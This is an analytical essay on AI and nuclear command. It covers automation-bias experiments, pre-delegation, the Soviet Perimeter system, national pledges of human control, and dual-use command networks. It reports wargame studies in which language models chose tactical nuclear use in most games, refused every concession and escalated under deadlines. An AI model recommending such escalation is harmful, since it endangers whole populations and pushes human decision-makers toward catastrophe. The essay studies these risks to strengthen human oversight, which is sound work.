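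If the president asks why an option is missing, an adviser can telephone the planner who removed it. If software removed it, the adviser may not be able to find out why. Saltini warns that operators may be unable to tell why a deep-learning system recommends a particular action. Rule-based software is easier to check, so this concern applies mainly to learned models.

Staff officers also disagree with each other, and some of that disagreement reaches the conference. A program produces one list at a time, so a staff that runs it once may not see how uncertain its recommendations are. Jensen and colleagues asked each language model every question five times, and for 24% of their crisis questions the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others.

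The reply therefore refutes the claim that any filtering by software takes control away from a leader, but it doesn't justify a menu that nobody on the staff can explain or rebuild. It also depends on officers questioning what the software gives them, an assumption that some experiments have tested.

### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a 2022 survey experiment in which about 9,000 adults in nine countries decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten images in seven to ten seconds each. In some rounds they received no advice. In the others, they gave an answer, received advice from either "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst", and could then change their answer. Whether the advice was right was decided at random.

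Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most, and the results fit. The estimated chance of people switching their answer after AI advice was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. The differences are small, and the last figure depends on a small group, since only 25 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly. Switching also doesn't always show automation bias, because the advice was sometimes right. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it surveyed the general public before most people had used a chatbot.

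In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university, using only the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer by eye. The survey group switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates were 18% for the survey group and 8% for the cadets.

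Kahn and colleagues suggest that training may explain the gap, though they say they can't prove it. Another possible reason is that the public tried less hard. In the practice rounds the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, which is close to guessing on a question with two answers. People who are guessing lose little by taking advice. The gap remained in a statistical model that adjusted for practice scores, but those scores are a rough measure of effort.

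The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but its trial counts cast doubt on this figure. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. Yet their totals of 1,592 and 516 are almost exactly the numbers expected if they had counted every easier round with AI advice (about 1,560 and 520). If they did, the 45% includes many rounds in which the person was right the first time and had no reason to switch.

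Rejecting good advice is also dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 even though, by their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian.

The cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. That is right if the label is true, but in the experiment the label gave no information about whether a particular piece of advice was right. Whoever writes the confidence statement on a list of strike options could therefore influence well-trained officers more than untrained ones.

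Neither experiment can show how a real command staff would behave. Volunteers identified aircraft alone and with nothing at stake, while a nuclear staff works as a group, under orders, on a question with no known right answer. The experiments also measured only reactions to advice people received, so they can't show whether anyone would notice a missing option. Paul Lushenko's surveys of American military samples, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that respondents trusted AI in theory and held cautious views on its use, but surveys measure opinions, not behavior under pressure.

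The experiments may also understate the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more such errors with automation that was consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Planning software that had worked well in years of exercises would be the consistently accurate kind.

### Language models in simulated crises

The studies of automation bias concern people who receive advice, but two studies from 2026 examine the advice itself. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne, of King's College London, had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked models to advise real countries in 76 written crisis scenarios.

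| | Payne, February 2026 | Jensen and colleagues, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | Eight, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
| Task | Play one side of a crisis for up to 40 turns | Recommend one response to one question |
| Amount of material | 21 games, 329 turns | About 380,000 answers, including other nuclear topics |
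| Responses available | 30, from surrender to all-out nuclear war | Five, from no escalation to nuclear use |
| Nuclear use | Tactical weapons in 95% of games | Under 2% of crisis answers for every model |
| Nuclear threats | Threats of strategic attack in 76% of games | 8% to 22% of crisis answers, depending on the model |

All-out nuclear war occurred three times in Payne's tournament. Gemini 3 Flash selected it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a move with a more aggressive one. No model selected any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

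The two results differ partly because a game contains many choices. Payne's games had about 31 each, counting both sides. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include at least one use. To reach 95%, the chance per choice would have to be about 9%. The rest of the difference probably comes from the games' design, in which each model faced an opponent that was also escalating and had a territory score to defend.

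GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne points out that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so their effect can't be fully separated from that of the scenarios' other details. The finding still matters because a president may have less than ten minutes to decide. A model that officials tested only in unhurried exercises could recommend something quite different in an emergency.

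Jensen and colleagues found that the name of the country changed the advice. In otherwise identical situations, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in an average of 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since states have different doctrines. Adding sentences to the prompt about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate for three of the eight models, by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. A staff officer who typed the question would therefore influence the answer somewhat, perhaps without knowing it.

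Consistency doesn't guarantee restraint either. Across all models, the five runs agreed on only 43% of crisis questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent, at 72%, and also recommended nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9% of answers.

Both studies tested general-purpose models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer ones since. A military system would have its own instructions, data and limits, and might behave better or worse. Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial", and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models'. Above all, neither study included a human leader who received the advice. The studies show that a model's recommendation can change with the deadline and the country, and from one run to the next, but they don't show whether a president would follow it.

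### Rules for this stage

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. For a leader's menu of options, the most familiar safeguard is human validation, in which a qualified person approves the software's output before it goes further. Its value depends almost entirely on what that person does before seeing the output. In the aircraft experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the advice, and most kept it. An officer who sees the software's ranking first has no earlier answer to keep. A good validation rule would therefore have officers write down their preferred options before they open the software's list. Kahn and colleagues also report that the best defenses against automation bias make users check outputs independently, while explanations that are too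 simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

Under a rule requiring independent sources, two staffs, or a staff and a program, would prepare options from separate data. This is the best protection against omissions, because an option missing from one list may appear on the other. It also takes the most time, so it suits peacetime planning and slow crises better than a response to incoming missiles. Two programs are a weaker substitute for two staffs. In the crisis scenarios of Jensen and colleagues, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models gave significantly different answers, so a comparison would often reveal disagreement. But agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed, since models trained on similar texts can make the same mistake.

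A ban on single recommendations would stop software from presenting a leader with only one strike. It is quick, easy to check in an exercise and close to what planners already do. But software could comply by adding two options that nobody would choose. The ban would work better if the list always had to include waiting, and if staff kept the rejected options where an adviser could read them. When Jensen and colleagues let models answer "none of the above", the models did so in 12 of 64 crisis answers, usually to combine options or attach conditions. This suggests how much a short list can leave out, even when experts write it carefully.

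Saltini and Pan would judge the whole system by its results. They suggest that states might agree to keep the risk of an accidental launch below, for example, 1 in 10,000,000 a year, whatever mix of people and software they use. They count drafting strike recommendations among the high-stakes uses that such a limit should govern. The limit would cover a recommendation based on false data about an attack, but not a list of options that left out a better response to a real attack, because a launch that a president orders on accurate information isn't an accident.

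The American political declaration on military AI comes close to these rules. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve such systems, partly to reduce automation bias. But it covers nuclear planning software only as one kind of military AI, and it doesn't specify what a trained officer must be able to see or change.

If a government adopted only one rule, the best choice would probably be to require officers to record their own options before they see the software's. The rule is easy to follow in peacetime, reveals nothing about sensors or targets, and leaves a written record that inspectors could compare with the software's list after an exercise. Officers might not have time to do this in the few minutes after a warning, and would then have to rely on options they had worked out beforehand.

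## Authority delegated in advance and automatic retaliation

The pledges are easiest to apply when a leader is alive, in contact with the forces and able to choose an option. Nuclear states also plan for an attack that kills the leader or cuts communications before the leader can give an order. To retaliate after such an attack, a government has to decide in advance who may act and what they may do, or build a machine that retaliates automatically. The pledges usually don't specify which human must be in control, or when.

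### Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders

In pre-delegation, a leader authorizes subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons in set circumstances. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) traces the American case through declassified papers. In 1956, Dwight Eisenhower allowed air defense forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. He approved broader guidelines in May 1957 and, in late 1959, instructions for the commanders of American forces in the Atlantic and in Europe and for the head of Strategic Air Command.

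According to Burr (2001), who edited a later release of the papers, the instructions covered a nuclear attack on the United States, missiles launched at it from a submarine, and a major assault, nuclear or conventional, on large American forces abroad. If Warsaw Pact armies had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons, the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. The authority lasted only until the commander could reach the president or someone empowered to act for him.

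Eisenhower tightened the drafts himself because he worried an officer might assume the authority by accident or on bad information. He said that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", and wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions. But Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific and lost contact with Washington for part of most days, reportedly passed the authority down to officers whose ships and bases often lost contact with him.

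The instructions also had to specify how a commander would know that an attack had happened. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, a text from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, required the commander to first try every available means of finding out. Once he had established that communication was impossible, he could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States". The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* refers instead to an attack that officers had authenticated by procedures the president approved, together with a loss of contact with the Joint Chiefs. Much of both documents is still secret, so they may contain other safeguards.

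John F. Kennedy kept the instructions, although his aide McGeorge Bundy warned him in January 1961 that a subordinate commander might start a nuclear war if he couldn't reach the president. Two years later Defense Secretary Robert McNamara worried that a commander could mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and concluded that pre-delegation was "not in the US interest". But in March 1964 he recommended updated instructions, which Lyndon Johnson approved in "basically the same" form.

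Research by Bruce Blair of the Brookings Institution, cited by the National Security Archive, indicates that pre-delegation continued at least through the late 1980s. In 1998, the Los Angeles Times article *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources who said some elements of it still existed. The White House declined to comment. It is not publicly known whether any American commander has such authority today.

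### The letters of last resort

A new British prime minister writes a letter to the commander of each of the country's four missile submarines, with orders for what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letter stays in a safe on board, and officials destroy it unopened when the prime minister leaves office. Accounts of the letters usually describe four possible orders: retaliate, hold back, use the commander's own judgement, or place the submarine under an ally's command.

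If a British prime minister's letter of last resort orders retaliation, the prime minister has already made the decision, and the submarine commander only has to establish that the government is gone. A letter that tells the commander to use his own judgement is a form of pre-delegation. Outsiders can't tell which kind the submarines carry, because the prime minister keeps the choice secret.

### Perimeter and its crew

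The Soviet Union prepared for the loss of its leaders with Perimeter, a system built around command missiles. After an attack, these missiles would fly over the country and send launch orders directly to missile silos, bypassing intermediate command centers.

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) explains how the system fitted into Soviet procedure. In peacetime the forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. When a warning arrived, the national leadership could send a "preliminary command" that made launch possible. Sending it probably took several people, since Podvig thinks the Soviet leader almost certainly couldn't order a launch alone. Because the command was not itself a launch order, leaders might have sent it fairly readily. It also authorized a reserve command post to order a launch if nuclear weapons had exploded and the post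 had lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post.

IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* describes the conditions as a series of if-then steps:

1. If someone had switched the system on, it looked for evidence that a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet territory. According to Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors.
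2. If it found such evidence, it checked whether any communication links to the General Staff still worked.
3. If they did, and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, it assumed that officials who could order a counterattack were alive, and shut down.
4. If the links were dead, it passed launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

On this account, the machine determined when authority passed to the crew, who then decided whether to launch. Some former Soviet officials remembered the system differently in interviews for a study that the Pentagon contractor BDM prepared in 1995. The National Security Archive published the study with *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). An article on the interviews, *The Dead Hand* (2009), reports that they cast doubt on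 whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed the system and raise the possibility that it needed no human approval.

Podvig's evidence on full automation is better because it comes from Soviet documents. They record a 1980s proposal to switch on an automatic mode in a "threatening period" and tell the adversary about it. The idea lacked support among the leadership, and the system never operated that way. But Podvig also says the record on Soviet nuclear accidents is fragmentary, and that nobody outside knows whether the crew could have weighed the situation or would have been under orders to launch as soon as authority reached them.

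Even less is known about Perimeter today. Schwartz and Horowitz write only that it may still be active in some form. Podvig thinks the basic Soviet procedure probably survives. But he notes that since 2020 Russian doctrine has mentioned nuclear use in response to reliable data about a missile launch, which suggests that Russia would be less inclined to wait for explosions before retaliating. Public sources don't establish whether Perimeter is on duty, has a crew, or has had newer software added.

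### Who judges the attack, and who chooses the response

These arrangements differ in who judges whether the attack has happened and who chooses the response. The table lists them from the most direct human decision to the least direct.

| Arrangement | Who judges that an attack has happened | Who chooses the response |
|---|---|---|
| Order given in the crisis | The leader, from advisers' reports | The leader |
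| Delegated authority, as under Eisenhower | The commander | The commander |
| Conditional order, as in a British letter that orders retaliation | The submarine's commander | The prime minister, perhaps years earlier |
| Perimeter with its crew | Sensors and software | The crew, to an unknown degree |
| Automatic system | Sensors and software | The leader, when switching it on |

An order given during the crisis is consistent with every pledge, as long as the leader really chooses to give it. The next table shows how the pledges apply to delegated authority, a conditional order and an automatic system.

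| Wording | Delegated authority | Conditional order | Automatic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi, 2024: "human control over the decision" | Fits | Fits | Unclear: is switching it on the decision? |
| India, February 2026: decisions "under human control" | Fits | Fits | Unclear, for the same reason |
| India, October 2026: decision "taken by humans" | Fits | Fits | Unclear, for the same reason |
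| United Kingdom, 2022: "human political control", "at all times" | Doubtful, since an officer decides | Fits, if the order sets the response | Doubtful, since no minister controls the launch |
| China, 2025: "ultimate responsibility" | Fits | Fits | Fits, if the leadership approved the system |
| Russia, 2026: "judgment" in a "decisive role" | Fits | Fits | Hard to reconcile with "judgment" |
| Pakistan: "meaningful human control" | Fits | Probably fits | Probably conflicts |
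| Trump–Xi, 2026, as Bessent reported it | Fits | Fits | Conflicts, if the system counts as AI |
| US–UK–French paper, 2022, and Seoul blueprint, 2024 | Fits | Fits | Conflicts |
| US texts of 2022 and 2026: the president's decisions | May not apply | Fits | Conflicts |
| Section 1638: "positive human actions" | May not apply | Fits | Conflicts, if the system counts as AI |

Almost every pledge allows a general to start a nuclear war, because the drafters were worried about machines and required only that a human decide. The main exception is Britain's promise of "political" control, which is hard to reconcile with a letter that leaves the choice to a submarine commander. The government could reply that political control was exercised when a minister chose to leave the decision to him.

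Read literally, the American texts cover only the president's decisions, so software could assess an attack and recommend targets to a commander with delegated authority without breaking the pledge. The government could answer that the commander is only carrying out what the president decided in advance. American policy in the 1950s supports this answer. *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*, on the website President and the Bomb, provides that any authorization given in advance "will be determined by the President". If that reading is right, the pledge covers the commander's actions, but the president's "decision" might be a document signed years before the attack.

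A crew like Perimeter's would satisfy the pledges that cover only the decision, if it was free to refuse. The 2022 wording of the United States, Britain and France is harder to satisfy because it also covers the steps that inform the decision. Nobody controls those steps in such a system, and everything the crew knows about the attack comes from the machine.

### Whether switching on a system counts as the decision

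A government could defend an automatic system by saying that a person made the decision in advance. The leader considered the circumstances, chose the conditions and the targets, and switched the system on. People often make conditional decisions, such as writing a will that takes effect after they die. On this view, the sensors only detect that the leader's condition has been met.

The argument is reasonable for a short period and a narrow condition. A leader who switches on a system for six hours in a war, after an attack has begun, has judged a situation close to the one in which it would fire, but one who switches it on in peacetime and leaves it running has not judged any particular attack. A leader who decides early also can't take account of later events, such as a message from the enemy that the explosion was an accident.

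The word "control" fits this defense less well than "decision" does. A leader who can still switch the system off controls it, but automatic retaliation is meant for when no leader can intervene, so this control would be gone by the time the system fired. India's October wording leaves out "control" and calls only for humans to take the decision. In this one respect it is easier to reconcile with an automatic system than the line Biden and Xi agreed, although it is stricter about a launch that a person merely fails to stop.

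The same defense fails under the 2022 wording, in which the three governments promised "human control and involvement" for all critical actions in executing a decision. If the leader made the decision by switching the system on, everything the system does afterwards is part of executing it, and the system breaks the promise by acting without that control. If the decision comes later, when the sensors report an attack, no human makes it, which also breaks the promise.

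### Deterrence against a decapitating strike, and the last check

A decapitating strike kills a country's leaders or cuts their communications before they can order retaliation. An enemy might be tempted to try one if it believed that no order would follow, and guaranteed retaliation would remove that incentive. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons leave so little time to respond that the United States may need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" (quoted in Schwartz and Horowitz, *Out of the Loop*, 2025, an earlier version of their paper).

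A better argument for automatic retaliation is that it can restrain a country's own leader. Two men with knowledge of Perimeter, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, said the Soviets meant it partly to restrain themselves, according to a Wired article that WarfareSims quotes in *Perimeter, again*. A leader who knows retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Perimeter also required explosions on Soviet soil, so a false satellite alarm like the one in September 1983 could not have met its conditions.

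An automatic system would remove the last person who could notice a mistake. Its two main conditions for retaliating, an explosion and the loss of communications, are not independent checks, because one event could meet both. An accidental or terrorist nuclear explosion in the capital would trigger the sensors and cut off communications with the General Staff at the same time. The system could then treat the explosion as an enemy strike, a mistake McNamara feared a human commander would make. A human might also decide not to respond. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might have left a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, unanswered on the assumption that it was an accident. A system with fixed conditions could not make that choice unless its designers had foreseen the case.

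Secrecy also weakens the argument from deterrence, because an automatic system can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. Podvig notes that the Soviet Union never tried to explain its command procedures to the United States. A state can also protect its retaliation in less dangerous ways, such as keeping submarines at sea with orders that people carry out, so the case for automation is strongest for states that doubt their forces would survive an attack. Horowitz and colleagues expect those states to be the most willing to accept the risks of automation. They add that a regime that fears a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that only a few trusted people control them.

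### Experiments on automated nuclear threats

An automatic system might also be useful to an aggressor. It is hard to threaten a nuclear-armed country convincingly, because carrying out the threat invites retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a leader can make the threat more believable by handing the launch to a computer, which won't take the consequences into account unless someone programs it to.

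Three survey experiments tested the idea. Each described a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft. In one version Putin kept control of the launch, while in the other Russian AI would launch automatically when early-warning systems detected the NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

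| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Versions of the threat each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Effect of automation on the estimated chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon | Up 12.3 percentage points | Also up | None (about 39% for both versions) |
| Effect on willingness to defy the threat | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | Down about 9 points |
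| Effect on the expected risk of an accidental launch | Up more than 13 points | Also up | No significant change |

In the first public experiment, automating the threat raised the share who strongly opposed defying Putin from 10.9% to 20%, but reduced overall support for defying him only from about 47% to 42%. The wording may have contributed to these effects, because the automated version included the statement that "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision. The researchers removed that statement from the later experiments to make the test harder, and the effect on the public's willingness to defy the threat was then no longer statistically significant.

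Members of Parliament (MPs) were less willing to defy the automated threat, which is odd because they did not think it more likely to be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought it easier to explain to voters why they had backed down from one. With 117 participants, nine points is a net change of roughly ten people. Each MP also read both versions and could have guessed what the researchers were comparing, though the paper cites research finding that this rarely changes results much.

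Making the threat explicit mattered at least as much as automating it. In the earlier version of the paper, participants in the first experiment began with a warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. Support for using missiles or aircraft was 54% after that warning and 45% after an explicit nuclear threat, automated or not. A leader could therefore get a similar effect without giving up any control.

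The experiments measured responses to a hypothetical crisis in which intelligence agencies confirmed that the system was on, which would be the hardest thing for a real aggressor to establish. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, published in War on the Rocks in August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz call the changes of 9 to 13 points "meaningful but modest". They also say that states would be very unlikely to share the source code that could prove such a system exists, and that governments would have a reason to bluff.

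### A reason to keep the wording loose

If threatening automatic retaliation works even slightly, a government that might want to make that threat has a reason to avoid a pledge that clearly rules it out. Under a pledge of "human control over the decision", it could switch on an automatic system, or pretend to, and maintain that its leader had made the decision. If it had pledged that people must authorize each launch after the attack begins, claiming to have switched one on would publicly break the pledge. A government that had kept that pledge for years would also find it harder to bluff about having such a system.

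Russia is the most obvious state with this incentive, because it has made nuclear threats over Ukraine and inherited Perimeter. Schwartz and Horowitz wrote in January 2026 that Russia had made no pledge of human control. Russia's report to the review conference a few months later described human judgment as decisive but made no commitment for the future. That wording fits the incentive but doesn't show that Russia chose it for this reason. Britain's strategy is also loosely worded, and secrecy or habit could explain either text.

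States that expect to be threatened have the opposite incentive. They gain if everyone accepts strict wording, even though compliance would be hard to verify. Schwartz and Horowitz propose a binding agreement against automated launch, which each country would also write into its own law. They say the United States and China have already informally agreed not to automate nuclear decision-making. The sentence from Lima supports that description only if switching on an automatic system does not count as deciding to use nuclear weapons.

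## Command systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces

Perimeter and the president's black book exist only for nuclear war, so a pledge about nuclear weapons clearly concerns them. Much of the equipment that informs nuclear decisions also serves conventional forces, and officials bought some of it with only conventional war in mind. A sensor, network or software tool that serves both kinds of force is a dual-use command system.

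Software bought to find tanks can fall outside a nuclear pledge without anyone intending it. The Biden administration's 2024 rule on AI and nuclear decisions doesn't apply at the time of purchase, and the office buying the software has no reason to think it does. The software becomes part of a nuclear decision later, when someone connects its output to a screen in a nuclear headquarters. The American political declaration on military AI covers the software from the start, but it has no provision on nuclear weapons.

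### Satellites and radars with two jobs

An infrared satellite detects the heat of a large rocket whatever warhead it carries. According to the Congressional Research Service, the American warning system has to determine whether an attack is under way against North America or "U.S. assets or allies". The network that would report a Russian nuclear strike therefore also has to report conventional missiles fired at a base abroad. The service also says that missile-warning radars overlap with some missile defenses, and that the hardened communications satellites known as AEHF serve both nuclear and conventional forces.

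A warning sensor can also take on a conventional role without being modified. In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) thought that only one American early-warning radar, at Fylingdales in England, was then likely to play a significant part in defending against non-nuclear ballistic missiles. He expected more radars to do so as those missiles gained range. He also thought early-warning satellites would probably be the best way to detect the launch of long-range gliding weapons, which ground radars would mostly miss.

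Suppose engineers update a radar's software to recognize conventional missiles faster, and test it only on those. If the same software also sorts tracks that might be nuclear, and if processing sensor data counts as critical to informing a decision about using nuclear weapons, then the 2022 promise by the United States, Britain and France covers the update, though the engineers may not know about the promise.

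### Joining NC3 to the wider network

Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or JADC2, is the Pentagon's project to link sensors and forces across all the services. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe its three parts as "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI belongs mainly to the middle part, where software takes in and analyzes information so that commanders can decide faster. The fourth of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). A later version, CJADC2, adds allies. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) lists the need to align with CJADC2 among the bureaucratic challenges of modernizing NC3.

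Joining nuclear and conventional command systems is meant to make them more resilient. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for nuclear matters, said in a July 2024 interview that the nuclear system was "completely separate" from the conventional one when he was a lieutenant, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The old approach was to put an expensive satellite into a high orbit that nobody could attack. Now that enemies can attack satellites there, he wants several routes for a message so that it can still get through if one fails.

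Gebara also expected "a lot less automation" in nuclear command than in conventional command. This is a sensible answer to fears about JADC2, but it covers only the nuclear side. Conventional forces can still automate without limit and pass the results to nuclear staff. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads the American campaign against Iran, said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, according to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* Nuclear staff who receive the output of such tools must either check it as fast as it arrives or use it unchecked.

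Outsiders do not know how far the connection has gone. In 2025 the GAO was still recommending that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide CJADC2 investments and measure progress, which suggests that the connection was patchy. Some of the new equipment may also be poorly suited to nuclear use. The satellites that the Pentagon's Space Development Agency is putting into low orbit, some of them for missile warning, will not be hardened against a nuclear explosion in space. Commanders who came to rely on them could lose them early in a nuclear war.

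### Conventional software in a nuclear headquarters

Strategic Command already uses AI to sort information. Admiral Correll told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to its mission and help it interpret "vast data streams" (quoted in Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). In October 2024, his predecessor, General Cotton, pointed to the potential for "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". These remarks don't identify the programs or show that output from a conventional targeting tool reaches the command.

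Scharre and Depp's *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026) gives only one example of continuing nuclear work, the use of AI to protect NC3 from hackers. Given the Pentagon's focus on planning and intelligence analysis, AI is more likely to influence nuclear commanders through ordinary intelligence reports than through software bought for them.

Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, also warns that a misconfigured conventional program could cause the accidental use of nuclear weapons. That seems less likely than a false report misleading someone who reads it, at least in the United States, where a launch still requires codes and crews.

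### A missile brigade leaves its garrison

Suppose two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are fighting a conventional war. A's air force uses a targeting program to find the mobile launchers firing at its bases. One night, one of B's missile brigades leaves its garrison, only to hide from air strikes. Its missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. The program labels the movement "launch preparation" with 88% confidence, because most of the launchers in its training data that moved at night fired soon afterwards.

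An air force analyst reviews the label. She has forty more to check, and her job is to say whether the vehicles are launchers that aircraft may attack. They are, so she approves the entry. Her decision doesn't depend on whether the brigade is about to fire, or with which warhead.

The entry then appears on a map that all of A's headquarters share. The map displays "launch preparation: confirmed" and omits the 88% and the question that the analyst was answering. Another program sends more sensors to the brigade, and they pick up radio traffic that any moving unit would produce. The summary now lists three indicators, although the sensors found the other two only because the program sent them in response to the first.

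The duty officers at A's nuclear command know that this brigade can carry nuclear warheads. They telephone the air force, where an officer describes what the same map shows. Their commander sends bomber crews to their aircraft and asks aides to wake the country's leader. B detects the activity at the bomber bases and moves its nuclear launchers out of their garrisons. A's program reports that movement too, and its label may be correct this time.

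An error rate that is acceptable in conventional war can be far too high for nuclear purposes. If the program examines 400 vehicles a day and mislabels 5% of them, it makes 20 mistakes a day. If analysts catch 90% of those, two a day still reach the map, or about 60 a month. An air force can tolerate that when a pilot or drone operator checks the target again before firing. A nuclear staff using the same map has no such check unless it arranges one.

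The table applies the pledges to this case and shows where each wording first has any effect.

| Wording | First point at which it applies | Effect there |
|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi, 2024, and India, October 2026: the decision to use nuclear weapons | A's leader considers a nuclear strike | A human must control or make the choice |
| India, February 2026: "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | The commander raises the alert | Little, since a human gave the order |
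| Britain, 2022: "human political control" | The commander raises the alert | Unclear, if no minister took part |
| Russia, 2026: "judgment" in a "decisive role" | The commander raises the alert | Little, since the commander used judgement |
| US–UK–French paper, 2022: actions "critical to informing" | The nuclear staff use the map entry, or earlier on a broad reading | Someone must control how the report reaches the leader |
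| US texts of 2022 and 2026: informing the president's decision to start or end nuclear use | Officers prepare to brief the president | A human must be in the loop for the briefing |
| Section 1638: "positive human actions in execution" | Forces carry out a launch order | People must act to launch |
| System-wide wording, as in UN General Assembly Resolution 80/23 | The shared map counts as part of the nuclear command system | The map needs human control and oversight |

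No wording clearly covers the initial error, when the program mislabels the brigade. The Chinese white paper's "relevant weapons systems" doesn't fit a program that only labels images, and Bessent's November 2026 formula about "major military actions" would hardly cover a label or a raised alert. The broad reading of the 2022 paper comes closest, but it is hard to apply in practice because the analyst's approval became critical to a nuclear matter only after she had given it. Nobody could have told her to take more care with this entry than with the other forty.

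People were in the loop throughout, but none of them checked whether B was preparing a nuclear launch. Saltini and Pan warn that errors can spread undetected through complex systems whether or not humans remain in the loop. Here, human approvals helped the error spread, because each one made the entry look more reliable to the next reader.

Sharing information could also have prevented the mistake. If the map had shown A's own air strikes near the garrison that afternoon, the nuclear staff might have guessed why the brigade was moving. Officers in the old, separate system might have learned of the movement from a satellite without knowing about the strikes. This is a good reason to give the nuclear staff the underlying reports rather than just a one-line conclusion.

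### When the shared system is the target

Shared systems are also dangerous because an enemy may attack them solely to win the conventional war. Scholars call the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces "entanglement". Russian and Chinese teams at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, use the term to cover missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, nuclear and conventional forces that operate side by side, and non-nuclear threats to nuclear weapons and their command systems. The Atlantic Council (2021) lists among the main works Barry Posen's 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation*, Caitlin Talmadge's 2017 article on whether a conventional war with the United States might lead China to use nuclear weapons, and a 2018 article by James Acton.

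Acton (2018) argues in *Escalation Through Entanglement* that non-nuclear weapons can increasingly threaten dual-use command systems in space or far from the fighting. He identifies two ways such attacks could lead to nuclear war, besides crisis instability, in which a state fears losing its forces unless it uses them first. In "misinterpreted warning", the victim mistakes the attack for preparation for a nuclear strike. In the "damage-limitation window", the victim fears losing the systems it would need to blunt a nuclear attack and acts while it still has them.

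In his 2019 essay, Acton uses the term "incidental attack" for a strike on a dual-use system carried out for conventional reasons. He argues that such attacks were becoming more likely and more dangerous because non-nuclear weapons had improved, the American nuclear system relied more on shared equipment, and cost-cutting after the Cold War had left it with fewer backups. He adds that China, Russia and the United States were developing plans for conventional war that included attacks on command systems.

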